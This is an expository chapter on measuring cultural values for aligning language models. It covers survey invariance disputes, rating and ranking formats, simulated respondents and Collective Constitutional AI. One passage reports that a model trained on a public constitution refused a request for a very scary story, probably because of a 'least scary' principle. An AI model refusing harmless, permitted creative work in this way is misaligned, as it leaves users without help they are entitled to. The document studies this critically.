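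The choice of method affects the conclusions. Simple averages of the answers suggested that universalism rose considerably in Poland between 2002 and 2012, while the approximate model showed no change. In Ireland, the averages were flat and the model showed a slight rise. Zercher and colleagues conclude that the averages are biased, but their own model passed only narrowly, so it seems safer to treat both trends as uncertain.

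### The dispute over the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey covers far more of the world, and researchers disagree about whether its summary scores need to pass these tests. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods started the main argument in 2016. They used data from 1981 to 2014 to test the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map and two newer indices by Welzel, including one for "emancipative values". They concluded that the scores were mostly not comparable, except among a few Western post-industrial societies.

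The emancipative values index combines 12 questions under four headings: autonomy (which qualities children should learn), choice (whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable), equality between men and women, and people's voice in decisions. Sokolov points out that Alemán and Woods tested a modified version with 11 questions, in only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each. He repeated the test with all 12 questions and 99 countries. Even configural invariance failed, because in every zone at least one question was related only weakly, or in the wrong direction, to the value it was meant to measure. Only "choice" passed, and by the approximate method it passed across all the countries.

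These results didn't persuade Welzel and Inglehart, the makers of the index. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they accept that answers to the questions may not correlate among individuals, but give three main arguments that this doesn't matter for an index of societies.

Their first argument is that culture exists at the level of the group. Random errors in individual answers cancel out when researchers average them, so patterns between countries are more reliable than patterns between people. Welzel calls the national level "no less real than the individual level" in a reply to the sociologist Maksim Rudnev, who posted it as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016). Sokolov answers that averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, whereas a translation fault or a national response style affects everyone in a country. If such an error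 affects several questions, it also makes them look more closely related across countries than they are. In his simulation, it could double the correlation.

The size of this effect in real data is less clear. Sokolov could check it only for "choice", because the other components failed the test. Correcting for measurement error modestly changed the correlation between a country's score on "choice" and its people's willingness to fight for their country, from −0.50 to −0.44. He plausibly suspects that the other components would do worse, since they failed the test, but he could not measure this for the same reason.

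Welzel and Inglehart also say that the index is formative, meaning that its components define it and needn't be related to one another, just as a health index might combine eyesight and blood pressure. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, objects that the data can never count against such a concept. If the answers aren't related in Uganda, its defenders can say that Ugandans haven't yet developed the value. A middling score is also ambiguous, because it could come from tolerance of homosexuality with little emphasis on children's independence, from the reverse, or from moderate views on both. Welzel replied that by this logic medicine couldn't define health. That is a fair defence of defining an ideal and measuring how close countries come to it. But Sokolov is right that this makes the index a normative standard, so a developer who wants to describe people's values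 needs something else.

The third argument concerns prediction. Welzel and Inglehart report that their value scores explain 60% to 80% of the variation in dozens of measures of development, cultural legacy and institutions across some 100 countries. Welzel, in *Measurement Equivalence?*, therefore defines equivalence as similar scores having similar links to other variables. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that comparing those links between countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, another response, adds that correlations can match a theory's predictions and still be biased, for example by response styles.

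Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) later added a more technical objection in *Non-Invariance?*, where they argue that failed tests often result from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. For example, if half of a country says yes to each of two questions, the correlation between the answers can be as high as 1. But if 95% say yes to the first and 50% to the second, it can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone understands both questions as people elsewhere do. A test could then detect a difference in correlations between countries that researchers wrongly attribute to culture.

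This is a good reason not to treat every failed test as proof of misunderstanding. Meuleman and colleagues answer that versions of factor analysis for ordered categories deal with the problem, and Sokolov had used one when he found that the index failed. Welzel's team maintained its position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), which describes the failures as artefacts that don't reduce the index's power to explain and predict.

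The two sides want the scores for partly different purposes. Welzel and Inglehart want to explain why some societies become more democratic, and a rough national index may be good enough for that. A developer building a target wants to know what people in a country believe, and a score can predict elections well without measuring those beliefs. For the developer's purpose, the critics' standard seems right, though their tests can reject usable data.

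Schwartz's questionnaire passed the metric test in Israel and 19 European countries, while Inglehart and Welzel's failed across most of the world. Some of the gap may well come from the wider range of countries in the second test, so these results don't show that Schwartz wrote better questions.

### Anchoring vignettes and other remedies

Better statistical analysis can't correct an error that it can't distinguish from a real difference, so in 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed collecting extra information with anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and then a few invented people on the same scale. The researcher replaces each raw self-rating with its position relative to that respondent's ratings of the invented people.

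Suppose the scale measures devotion to one's parents from 1 to 5. Ana phones her mother on public holidays, and Bela visits hers every Sunday.

| | Own rating | Rating of Ana | Rating of Bela | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Between Ana and Bela |
| Respondent 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Level with Bela |

Respondent 1 has the higher raw rating, but respondent 2 ranks as more devoted after her rating is adjusted for how strictly she rated the vignettes. In King's best-known example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but adjusting for the vignettes reversed the order.

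The method assumes that people apply the scale to themselves as they apply it to the invented people, which fails if modesty makes them harsher on themselves. It also assumes that everyone understands each vignette in the same way, but a Sunday visit may seem generous where parents and children live in different cities and rather cold where they usually share a house. This second assumption is itself a kind of measurement invariance, so the problem remains, though it may be smaller for descriptions of behaviour. Vignettes are better at correcting for differences in standards of judgement than at comparing values whose meaning depends on local custom.

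Other remedies also make assumptions. Approximate tests work best when the differences between countries are small and tend to cancel out, and they can mislead when a few countries are very different. A related technique, alignment, estimates national averages without requiring exact equality. In *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, alignment gave usable averages for liberal ideas of democracy in 60 countries, while the approximate test did not. With only one question on a topic, researchers can't run any of these statistical tests and have to assume that the question means the same thing everywhere. A developer who uses only the question about adult children's duty to their parents has to make that assumption.

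### How much country explains

These problems affect how to read the August 2026 study in which Wightman and colleagues compared language models with respondents to the European Social Survey. They put each question to each model 20 times and took its most common answer. For each person and question, they calculated

closeness = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

and averaged the results. A respondent's country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in closeness to Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. Country and 15 social characteristics together explained from 27.8% to 42.8%.

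On average across models, Swedes were closest and Bulgarians furthest, with a gap of 0.090. The largest gap within any social characteristic was 0.051, between Protestants and Muslims. Countries might differ only because their populations differ in education, religion and so on, so the team reweighted each country to have roughly the same mix. The spread between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.032 to 0.029.

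A shared shift in how people answer would also look like an effect of country in these figures. On a six-point scale, a gap of 0.090 is about half a point, so intercept differences of that size could produce that gap if they consistently moved one country's answers away from the models'. Wightman and colleagues found that a tendency to give extreme answers doesn't explain their main results, though it may matter for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often chose the middle of the scale. That check wouldn't detect a translation fault. They also cite Davidov's study as a sign that the concepts are stable enough across countries, but their measure compares the answers themselves, and metric invariance isn't enough for that.

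On Schwartz's 21 items alone, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, both in absolute terms and relative to the social characteristics. The full set also includes questions about gay rights, climate change and the European Union, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that such questions may capture a country's politics and media. Differences in how comparable the questions are across countries could also contribute. The finding that country explains a fifth of the variation applies to a particular set of questions, and a developer who chose others could get a different figure.

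### What to do when invariance fails

A failed test doesn't always change the conclusion. The easiest response is to repeat the comparison without the suspect items and see whether the countries' ranking changes. If it does, the developer has a few options.

Dropping items can make a score comparable but narrower. Only the questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality would remain in the emancipative values index, and none of them covers ageing parents. Dropping countries removed 53 of Zercher and colleagues' 90 groups in the exact test. It also removes the places where people answer differently, which are often the ones a developer most needs to learn about.

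**Comparing only patterns.** With metric invariance, a developer can check whether a model reproduces the link between religion and tradition in each country without comparing the countries' averages. *Multilingual != Multicultural* similarly ranks topics by the share of people who favour each one and checks only whether a model's answers give the same ranking. A tendency to agree with everything would raise all the shares but mostly leave the order unchanged. The method isn't very sensitive, though, because countries favour similar topics. Most pairs of countries in that study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model could match one country fairly well by imitating another.

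The developer can keep the targets separate, judging the model's answers for each country against that country's own data without placing the countries on a common scale. This suits the woman's question, since she needs to know which positions people around her consider defensible, not whether they are more traditional than the Dutch. However, the developer can't then claim, for example, that "the model represents Swedes better than Bulgarians". The developer also still needs the same tests within a country if its people answer in different languages, or to compare its Catholics with its Muslims.

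## Collecting ratings, free text and ranked values

A developer who judges a model against each country separately still has to find out what people there think about cases like the woman's. The standard questionnaires don't ask about such cases, and a choice between Answer A and Answer B reveals too little. Researchers have therefore asked people for ratings on several criteria, for answers in their own words, or for a ranking of the values that bear on a case. An annotator who would have chosen Answer A might supply any of these instead:

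| Format | What the annotator might supply | What the developer learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | "Shows concern for the father": A 5, B 3. "Leaves the decision to her": A 1, B 2 | Where each answer is strong or weak |
| Free text | "Tell her to stay, unless her brother can help" | Conditions, and options that neither answer mentions |
| Ranked values | 1. Her father's company 2. Fairness between siblings 3. Her career | The stated reason for the choice |

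### Ratings on several criteria

An annotator who thinks both answers are bad can rate each 2 out of 5, whereas a pairwise choice would record only which one they preferred. Annotators can also rate an answer separately for tact, accuracy or anything else the developer asks about.

The main drawback of ratings is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another 81%. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

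It isn't clear whether ratings or comparisons are easier to collect. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a trial in which eight people judged image captions faster and more consistently when comparing them than when rating them. These results may not hold for long answers to moral questions.

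A compromise is to ask how much better one answer is than the other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". This gap is consistent with weak preferences being less stable, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Developers lose the strength of each preference when they reduce the grade to a win or loss.

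*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how different ways of handling ratings affect a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings, with about three people rating each answer. All the prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone who believes in patriarchy.

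Rating answers on separate criteria revealed mixed judgements that a single choice would have hidden. Of the answers people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotyped. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so if 50% of women called an answer toxic, for instance, 45% of men would. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants'. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five criteria, so a developer who compared only countries would have missed these differences.

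### The 22% and 53% results

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small open models on the toxicity ratings using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

| How the researchers processed the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | 0.242 |
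| Three-point scale, every rating kept | 0.225 |
| Agree or disagree, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average for each answer | 0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote for each answer | 0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the binary one (0.242 against 0.198). The binary scale records whether someone agrees or disagrees with a statement about one answer. The experiment didn't test choices between two answers, so it doesn't show that ratings work better than those choices. The researchers made the binary data by merging points on the five-point scale and discarding neutral ratings. People given only two options might have answered differently, and some of the difference in performance may come from having less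 data.

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement is useful information, but averaging also removes disagreement, and it did nearly as well. A likelier explanation is that majority voting works badly with three people and a five-point scale. When all three chose different points, the researchers picked one at random, which would explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Using only unanimous ratings did worst, but people agreed completely on only about 15% of answers, so those models had far less training data.

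A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that a model reflects its raters' values. The score depends on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity, and the raters disagreed about what was toxic. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, but both could have matched their own raters equally well. Testing this would require asking more people from each group to rate the new answers.

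Toxicity ratings would not help with the woman's question, because Answers A and B are both polite. A developer could instead ask raters how well each answer respects what children owe their parents. But ratings cover only the criteria the developer thought to include, and the developer may never have considered others, such as what siblings owe each other.

### Answers in people's own words

Open questions let people raise whatever they like. PRISM, the conversation dataset described earlier, includes one that asked its 1,500 participants to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave. Their answers averaged about 40 words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Coelho and Hale sorted the answers by the values they mentioned, using a list based partly on Schwartz's theory, and recorded whether each person wanted the value, rejected it or had mixed feelings.

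Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But the participants who explained what they meant by truth disagreed. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted unpopular views or knowledge that political correctness might suppress. A model that followed expert consensus on vaccines would satisfy some of the people who asked for truth and annoy others. Training a reward model on their pooled choices would settle which kind of answer to favor without anyone having made that decision.

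People disagreed about whether a model should seem human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Some asked for warmth or even the illusion of empathy, while others found a humanlike model creepy or worried that AI would replace human relationships. People also disagreed about safety restrictions, with 65% of those who mentioned them in favour and 23% against.

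Many answers included conditions. One participant wrote that the model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and others accepted aggressive language only on request. A pairwise choice can't distinguish a default from an exception, but developers need that distinction for steerable pluralism, in which the model adopts a perspective when a user asks. The question asked people to describe any changes they wanted between contexts, so conditions may be less common in unprompted answers.

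The answers give some support to setting out the options by default in the woman's case. About 18% of participants objected to a model that pushes its own views or is biased, and many of them wanted it to leave decisions to the user. Only one of the 1,500 participants mentioned honouring elders, but they were thinking about chatbots, so this doesn't show that the others don't care about their parents. Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind" preferences and warn that people may leave out qualities they take for granted. An open question about the woman's dilemma would be more useful to a developer than one about AI in general.

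People's choices don't always match what they say they want. Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to measure how often this happens, but it shows how training on choices could make a model less truthful even if its users value truth.

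### Agreement between coders

Free text has to be coded before it can be analysed, and people code it inconsistently. In one study, one researcher coded all the answers, a second independently coded a tenth of them, and a language model coded the full set. The two researchers' agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with the human coding was 0.55 on the same tenth and 0.51 on the full set.

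Suppose two coders each find a value in 20% of the answers and their κ is 0.49. When one coder finds the value in an answer, the other will find it there only about 59% of the time. Coders can therefore agree on how common a value is even when the code for any one person's answer is unreliable. Developers could use these codes to see roughly which requests are common, but shouldn't use them to build profiles of individual users.

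The model did about as well as a second person, though the comparison on the full set may overstate its performance because the main human coder had already seen its results. It also applied codes more freely. When the researchers had a model build its own list of codes, the codes became too broad or redundant as it read more answers. Much of the disagreement between human coders arose because each consistently interpreted codes such as "helpful" in a different way, so better definitions and discussion between coders would probably reduce it.

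### Ranking values for one situation

Ranking requires less of this interpretation because annotators name the values themselves. Yao and colleagues used rankings to build Re³Culture, a dataset of situated value priorities, meaning how a person ranks values in one concrete situation. More than 700 people took part, with at least 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

The researchers screened people for cultural affiliation using several signs, including nationality, language, length of residence and self-described identity. They also sought a spread of ages and genders, of regions in the three larger countries, and of ethnic groups in Singapore, but the samples don't exactly mirror the national populations. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded many people of the father's age.

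Each participant first answered Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire and one based on Hofstede's dimensions. They then worked through the following steps for a series of topics:

1. Choose a topic and subtopic from a list, and write three to five principles about how people should behave, ranked by importance.
2. Choose a question on the topic and rate how important it is in their culture, how differently other cultures would judge it, and how plausible it is in real life. A question that scores below 4 on any of these goes back, and they choose another.
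3. Pick the values that matter for the question from a prepared list, add any that are missing, and rank them.
4. Write an answer guided by that ranking, then describe answers that would be inappropriate.

Participants gave both their own view and the view they thought their community would expect. The researchers told them to keep the two apart and to avoid stereotypes. The dataset contains more than 20,000 principles and answers to more than 6,000 questions.

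The woman's question would fit the subtopic "obligations and responsibilities of family members". An invented participant in South Korea might fill in the form like this (with only her top principle shown):

| Part of the form | What she thinks her community expects | Her own view |
|---|---|---|
| Top principle | People are encouraged to look after their parents in person | People should avoid leaving all the care to one child |
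| Ranked values | 1. Duty to parents 2. The family's good name 3. Success at work | 1. The father's safety and company 2. Fairness between siblings 3. Freedom to choose |
| Answer | Stay while he needs help most days | Ask your brother to share the care, and go if he agrees |
| Answer to avoid | "Paid carers can replace you" | "It's selfish to want to go" |

If this participant had to choose between the original two answers, she might pick A because she was thinking of her community, or B because she was thinking of herself. The form records these two perspectives separately, along with a solution that neither answer contains. It also separates norms from values, so a developer could use the left column to tell the woman what her neighbours may think, and the right column to find out which positions people actually hold.

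However, like a set of sharply different candidate answers, the prepared list might prompt participants to rank a value they had never thought about, such as the family's good name. The test for cultural distinctiveness also removes questions that participants expect people everywhere to judge alike. Many participants may see the woman's dilemma that way and would have to reject it.

### Differences within and between cultures

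On Schwartz's questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A sample of young people from Seoul, for example, could therefore misrepresent South Korea almost as badly as a sample from Japan would. Small groups have noisier averages, which widens the gaps between them. But Yao and colleagues found that demographic groups differed more from the full sample than random subsets did, so noise doesn't fully explain the gaps.

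The comparison between cultures is less certain. Translation and response styles could widen the 0.354 gap, for the reasons in the previous section. But China, Japan and South Korea share Confucian influences, and a dataset that included Brazil or Nigeria might well show larger differences.

People's own views were similar, but not identical, to what they thought their communities expected. Yao and colleagues suggest that perceived expectations may exaggerate the most visible norms and lag behind changes in what people believe. Suppose 70% of people privately think the woman could reasonably go, but most of them assume everyone else would disapprove. A model trained on perceived expectations would warn her of disapproval that most people don't feel. The warning might still be useful if the neighbours acted on their false assumption, so a developer should record both personal views and perceived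 expectations, and label them clearly.

### How well questionnaires predict rankings

The researchers also tested whether a person's questionnaire scores predicted how they ranked values in particular situations. They used a language model to map the values participants had chosen onto Schwartz's ten values, then checked whether each pair of values in a ranking had the same order in the questionnaire. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other participants' questionnaires generally predicted a person's rankings less accurately the more they differed from that person's own, so the scores carried some information, but very little about what someone would put first in a given case.

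Random mistakes by the language model would push the result towards 50%, but they would have to be very common to change the conclusion. If the model reversed one pair in five, the true figure would still be only 55%. Errors that consistently favoured certain values could distort the result more. The questionnaire's low reliability also weakens the prediction, though any developer who uses the questionnaire has the same problem.

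Priorities also varied by topic. Averaged across the four cultures, conformity received more weight than self-direction on questions of law and rights (0.201 against 0.153). On personal life choices, self-direction received about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 against 0.115). The woman's question could fall under either of two listed topics, family matters or life choices between stability and freedom. Because participants choose the topic before they rank the values, the label might influence which value they put first. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same question under different topic labels.

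### The swapped-values test

A participant's value ranking is useful only if it relates to their written answer. To check this, Yao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer fitted the participant's ranked values, then repeated the test with the top two values swapped.

| Judgement | Original order | Top two values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fits the values | 95.3% | 84.5% |
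| Answer clearly follows their order | 34.9% | 12.5% |
| Answer conflicts with the values or their order | 4.7% | 15.5% |

(The answers in the second row are also part of the first.) Reversing the order made conflicts about three times as common, so the order does carry information. But most answers also fitted the reversed order, and only about a third clearly showed which value came first. For example, the answer "Ask your brother to share the care" would suit both someone who puts the father first and someone who puts fairness first. So for most questions, which values are listed seems to matter more than their exact order.

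The rate of agreement is also high partly because the instructions told participants to write an answer guided by the ranking they had just made. A person could decide that the woman should stay, choose values to justify it, and pass the test. A better test would collect the answer and the ranking several weeks apart.

Researchers need the ranking as well as the answer, because people reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In one example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public order, so they might disagree about a true report that caused panic.

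### Simulated respondents

Having a language model fill in the forms as, for instance, a 60-year-old woman from Osaka would be much cheaper. Yao and colleagues compared such simulated respondents with their participants. Telling a model which culture or demographic group to imitate brought its answers closer to people's, but random subsets of the real participants were still considerably closer to the full sample.

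The simulations also varied too little between demographic groups. In nearly all the cultures, they were closer to what participants thought their communities expected than to participants' own views. They matched people aged 18 to 44 better than older people, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. The small number of real participants in the smaller groups may explain part of the mismatch there, but it wouldn't explain why the simulations varied too little.

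These faults are serious for the woman's question. Simulated Korean respondents would probably repeat the familiar account of filial duty, miss the people who privately reject it, and represent the father's generation worst. A developer could still use simulations to test a form's wording before paying real people to complete it.

### Language models in the collection process

People supplied the rankings in Re³Culture, but language models helped decide which questions they saw. GPT-5.2 first sorted candidate questions by whether answering them required a value judgement. On 100 test questions, its choice among four categories matched the human annotators' choice 69 times, and its decision to keep or discard the question matched theirs 81 times. It wrongly discarded 12 of the 55 questions that the annotators considered value-laden.

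A later filter is more worrying because it kept a question only if models playing members of different cultures gave sufficiently different answers. The simulations were poor at representing variety within a culture, yet they determined which questions counted as culturally revealing. If the models all assumed that every culture would tell a daughter to stay, the filter could remove the question about her before any participant saw it. Participants had no way to restore good questions that the filter had removed, although they could reject bad ones that got through.

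This affects the situated rankings more than the questionnaire results. The gaps of 0.306 and 0.354 come from participants' own answers to fixed items, so the question filters didn't affect them. The swapped-values test depends heavily on a model's judgement. Replacing the models with people wouldn't remove the problem, because Coelho and Hale's human coders agreed so little. But a developer could have several people check a random sample of the discarded questions and coded values and measure the error rate.

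### Costs and a combined design

Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000, or roughly 22 cents per rating. They excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. Free text is also cheap to collect, but someone has to read it, and PRISM's answers total about 60,000 words.

Ranked values cost more. Yao and colleagues paid local companies about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and management. If each view of the woman's question took 20 minutes, getting both views from 100 people would cost about $1,000 in China and $1,900 in Japan. A hundred pairwise choices at the earlier price of 50 cents each would cost $50.

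A developer could limit the expense by using the formats in turn. A few dozen people in each country could first answer an open question about the woman's dilemma, which would reveal positions and conditions the developer hadn't considered. A larger representative sample could then rate how defensible each position is, providing the information needed for the earlier target statement. A smaller group could complete the ranked form to supply reasons. Some people in every group should answer twice so that the developer can measure reliability.

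Even then, two people who rank "duty to parents" first may mean different things by it. One may think the woman has to live near her father, and the other that she has to make sure he is well looked after, which she could do from abroad. The developer would have to ask them what the duty requires before writing it into a specification.

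## Writing principles with public input

A developer who knows what people value still needs a text for training a model. The best-known format is a constitution, a set of principles such as "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than crowdworkers' choices in RLHF. Members of the public can also help write the constitution, so that a few employees aren't the only ones deciding which values a model follows.

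### How a principle becomes training data

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the standard method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model answers a prompt, critiques its answer against one principle, and revises the answer. The developers train the model on the revised answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to further prompts, and a judging model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices, then proceed as in RLHF.

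Suppose the judging model has to choose between Answer A (stay) and Answer B (go). It would probably pick B given the principle about autonomy, but it might pick A given a principle about helping communities flourish. Nobody has asked people about her case, so the result depends on how the judging model reads each principle.

A newer method, deliberative alignment, trains a model on reasoning as well as answers. Chalkidis (2025) explains in *Decoding Alignment* that models generate this reasoning, so people don't have to write it.

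### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked members of the American public for principles and trained a model on them. The team, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. Participants also had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

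Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report crimes.

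### Agreement across opinion groups

In a simple vote, a large group can outvote a small one every time. To prevent this, Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, and multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree) × …

Huang and colleagues found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants.) With groups of those sizes, two invented statements would score as follows:

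| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Y | 90% | 20% | 65% | 0.18 |

Y would win an ordinary vote, but X has twice the score. The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agree with it.

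Chance probably affected which statements got in. Statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller group. An agreement rate of 85% among 49 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The rule also protects only the groups the software finds. If the larger group included 50 devout Catholics who all rejected a statement, they would lower the group's agreement rate by only about 7 points. The researchers didn't break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone, so the study can't show whether religious minorities accepted the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which seems right for minorities inside a group.

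If a developer treated countries as the groups, each extra country would lower the scores. A statement with 85% agreement in each of five countries would score only 0.44. To meet the same cut-off, it would need about 94% agreement in every country, and few statements about how to live would reach that level.

### Why the rule favours vague statements

Two of the researchers' opening statements resembled the woman's dilemma. Under one, the AI would put the common good before "individual preferences or rights", and under the other, it would put individual liberty before "collective welfare". Neither won enough agreement across the groups. Under the final constitution, however, the model should choose the response that most respects human autonomy and also the one that most encourages the common good. People can agree to both principles because neither specifies which value takes priority.

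This is likely to happen on other topics too, because each added detail gives some group a reason to object. Suppose 95% of each group agree that advice should respect family obligations, which gives a score of 0.90. If 80% of one group and 40% of the other agree that a daughter should turn down a job to care for her father, the score is 0.32. The constitution would include the first statement and leave out the second, although only the second would settle what to tell the daughter.

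Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also gave equal weight to all 75 principles that remained after they merged similar statements. Suppose two of these favour Answer A, three favour Answer B, and the judging model splits evenly on the other 70, which include "most creative" and "least scary". B would win 38 of the 75 comparisons, and the reward model would learn a score gap of about 0.03, compared with 0.41 for the 60–40 split among annotators. The five principles that matter would hardly affect the score, and how the judging model applied the other 70 could easily reverse the preference for B.

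Klingefjord and colleagues make the related criticism that people who vote for the same vague comment may not share a value. One of their examples is unfair, though. They list "The AI should not give advice" as a shared value the process produced, but Huang's team had rejected that statement because too few participants agreed with it.

Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as evidence of common ground. They also argue that people are less likely to reject a constitution if they feel it represents them. General principles can be enough for some purposes. *C3AI* (2025) cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, though specific principles were better for steering finer details. But harmlessness doesn't help to choose between Answers A and B, since both are harmless.

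A better defence is that people who disagree about the woman's duty may still agree on how a model should handle their disagreement. The public constitution favours responses that reflect all sides of a situation and acknowledge more than one correct answer. Together with the principle about autonomy, this supports setting out the options for her, as in Overton pluralism. To choose which options to include, a developer would still need evidence of what people around her consider defensible.

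### From statements to instructions

The researchers had to reword the statements to use them in training. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as little as possible, but the new form turns a minimum standard into something to maximise. Someone could agree that an AI shouldn't be scary without wanting the least scary answer to every request. When the researchers asked for "a very scary story about death", the model trained on the public constitution refused, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The "least scary" principle seems the most likely cause of the refusal, though a single example can't prove it.

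### Differences between the two models

These two models differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the 75 principles, and the Standard model used a constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and was using to train Claude at the time. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

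| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The two ratings use Elo scores, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into points. A gap of 22 points means that the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons, so people noticed little difference. (The paper's table labels the last row "harmfulness", which would make the Public model the better one, but its text calls the same figures harmlessness.)

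The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution mentions. On another test, its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had said how an AI should behave, and many wanted it to be impartial. A constitution can therefore reflect their wishes without leading a model to match the distribution of Americans' opinions.

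The constitutions also differed on culture. Anthropic's had four principles about people outside the West or in poorer countries, including one that favours the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". None of the 75 public principles mentions such people, although one of the opening statements was about respecting non-Western perspectives. The closest principle is about accepting people of different races, religions and economic backgrounds. The omission isn't very surprising in a constitution written by Americans, but it shows the risk of applying principles agreed in one country to people elsewhere. Anthropic's wording also has a weakness, because the judging model has to predict what would offend "a non-western audience" as a whole, and people in Lagos and Osaka object to different things.

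### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, combines principles with detailed rules and examples. The company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

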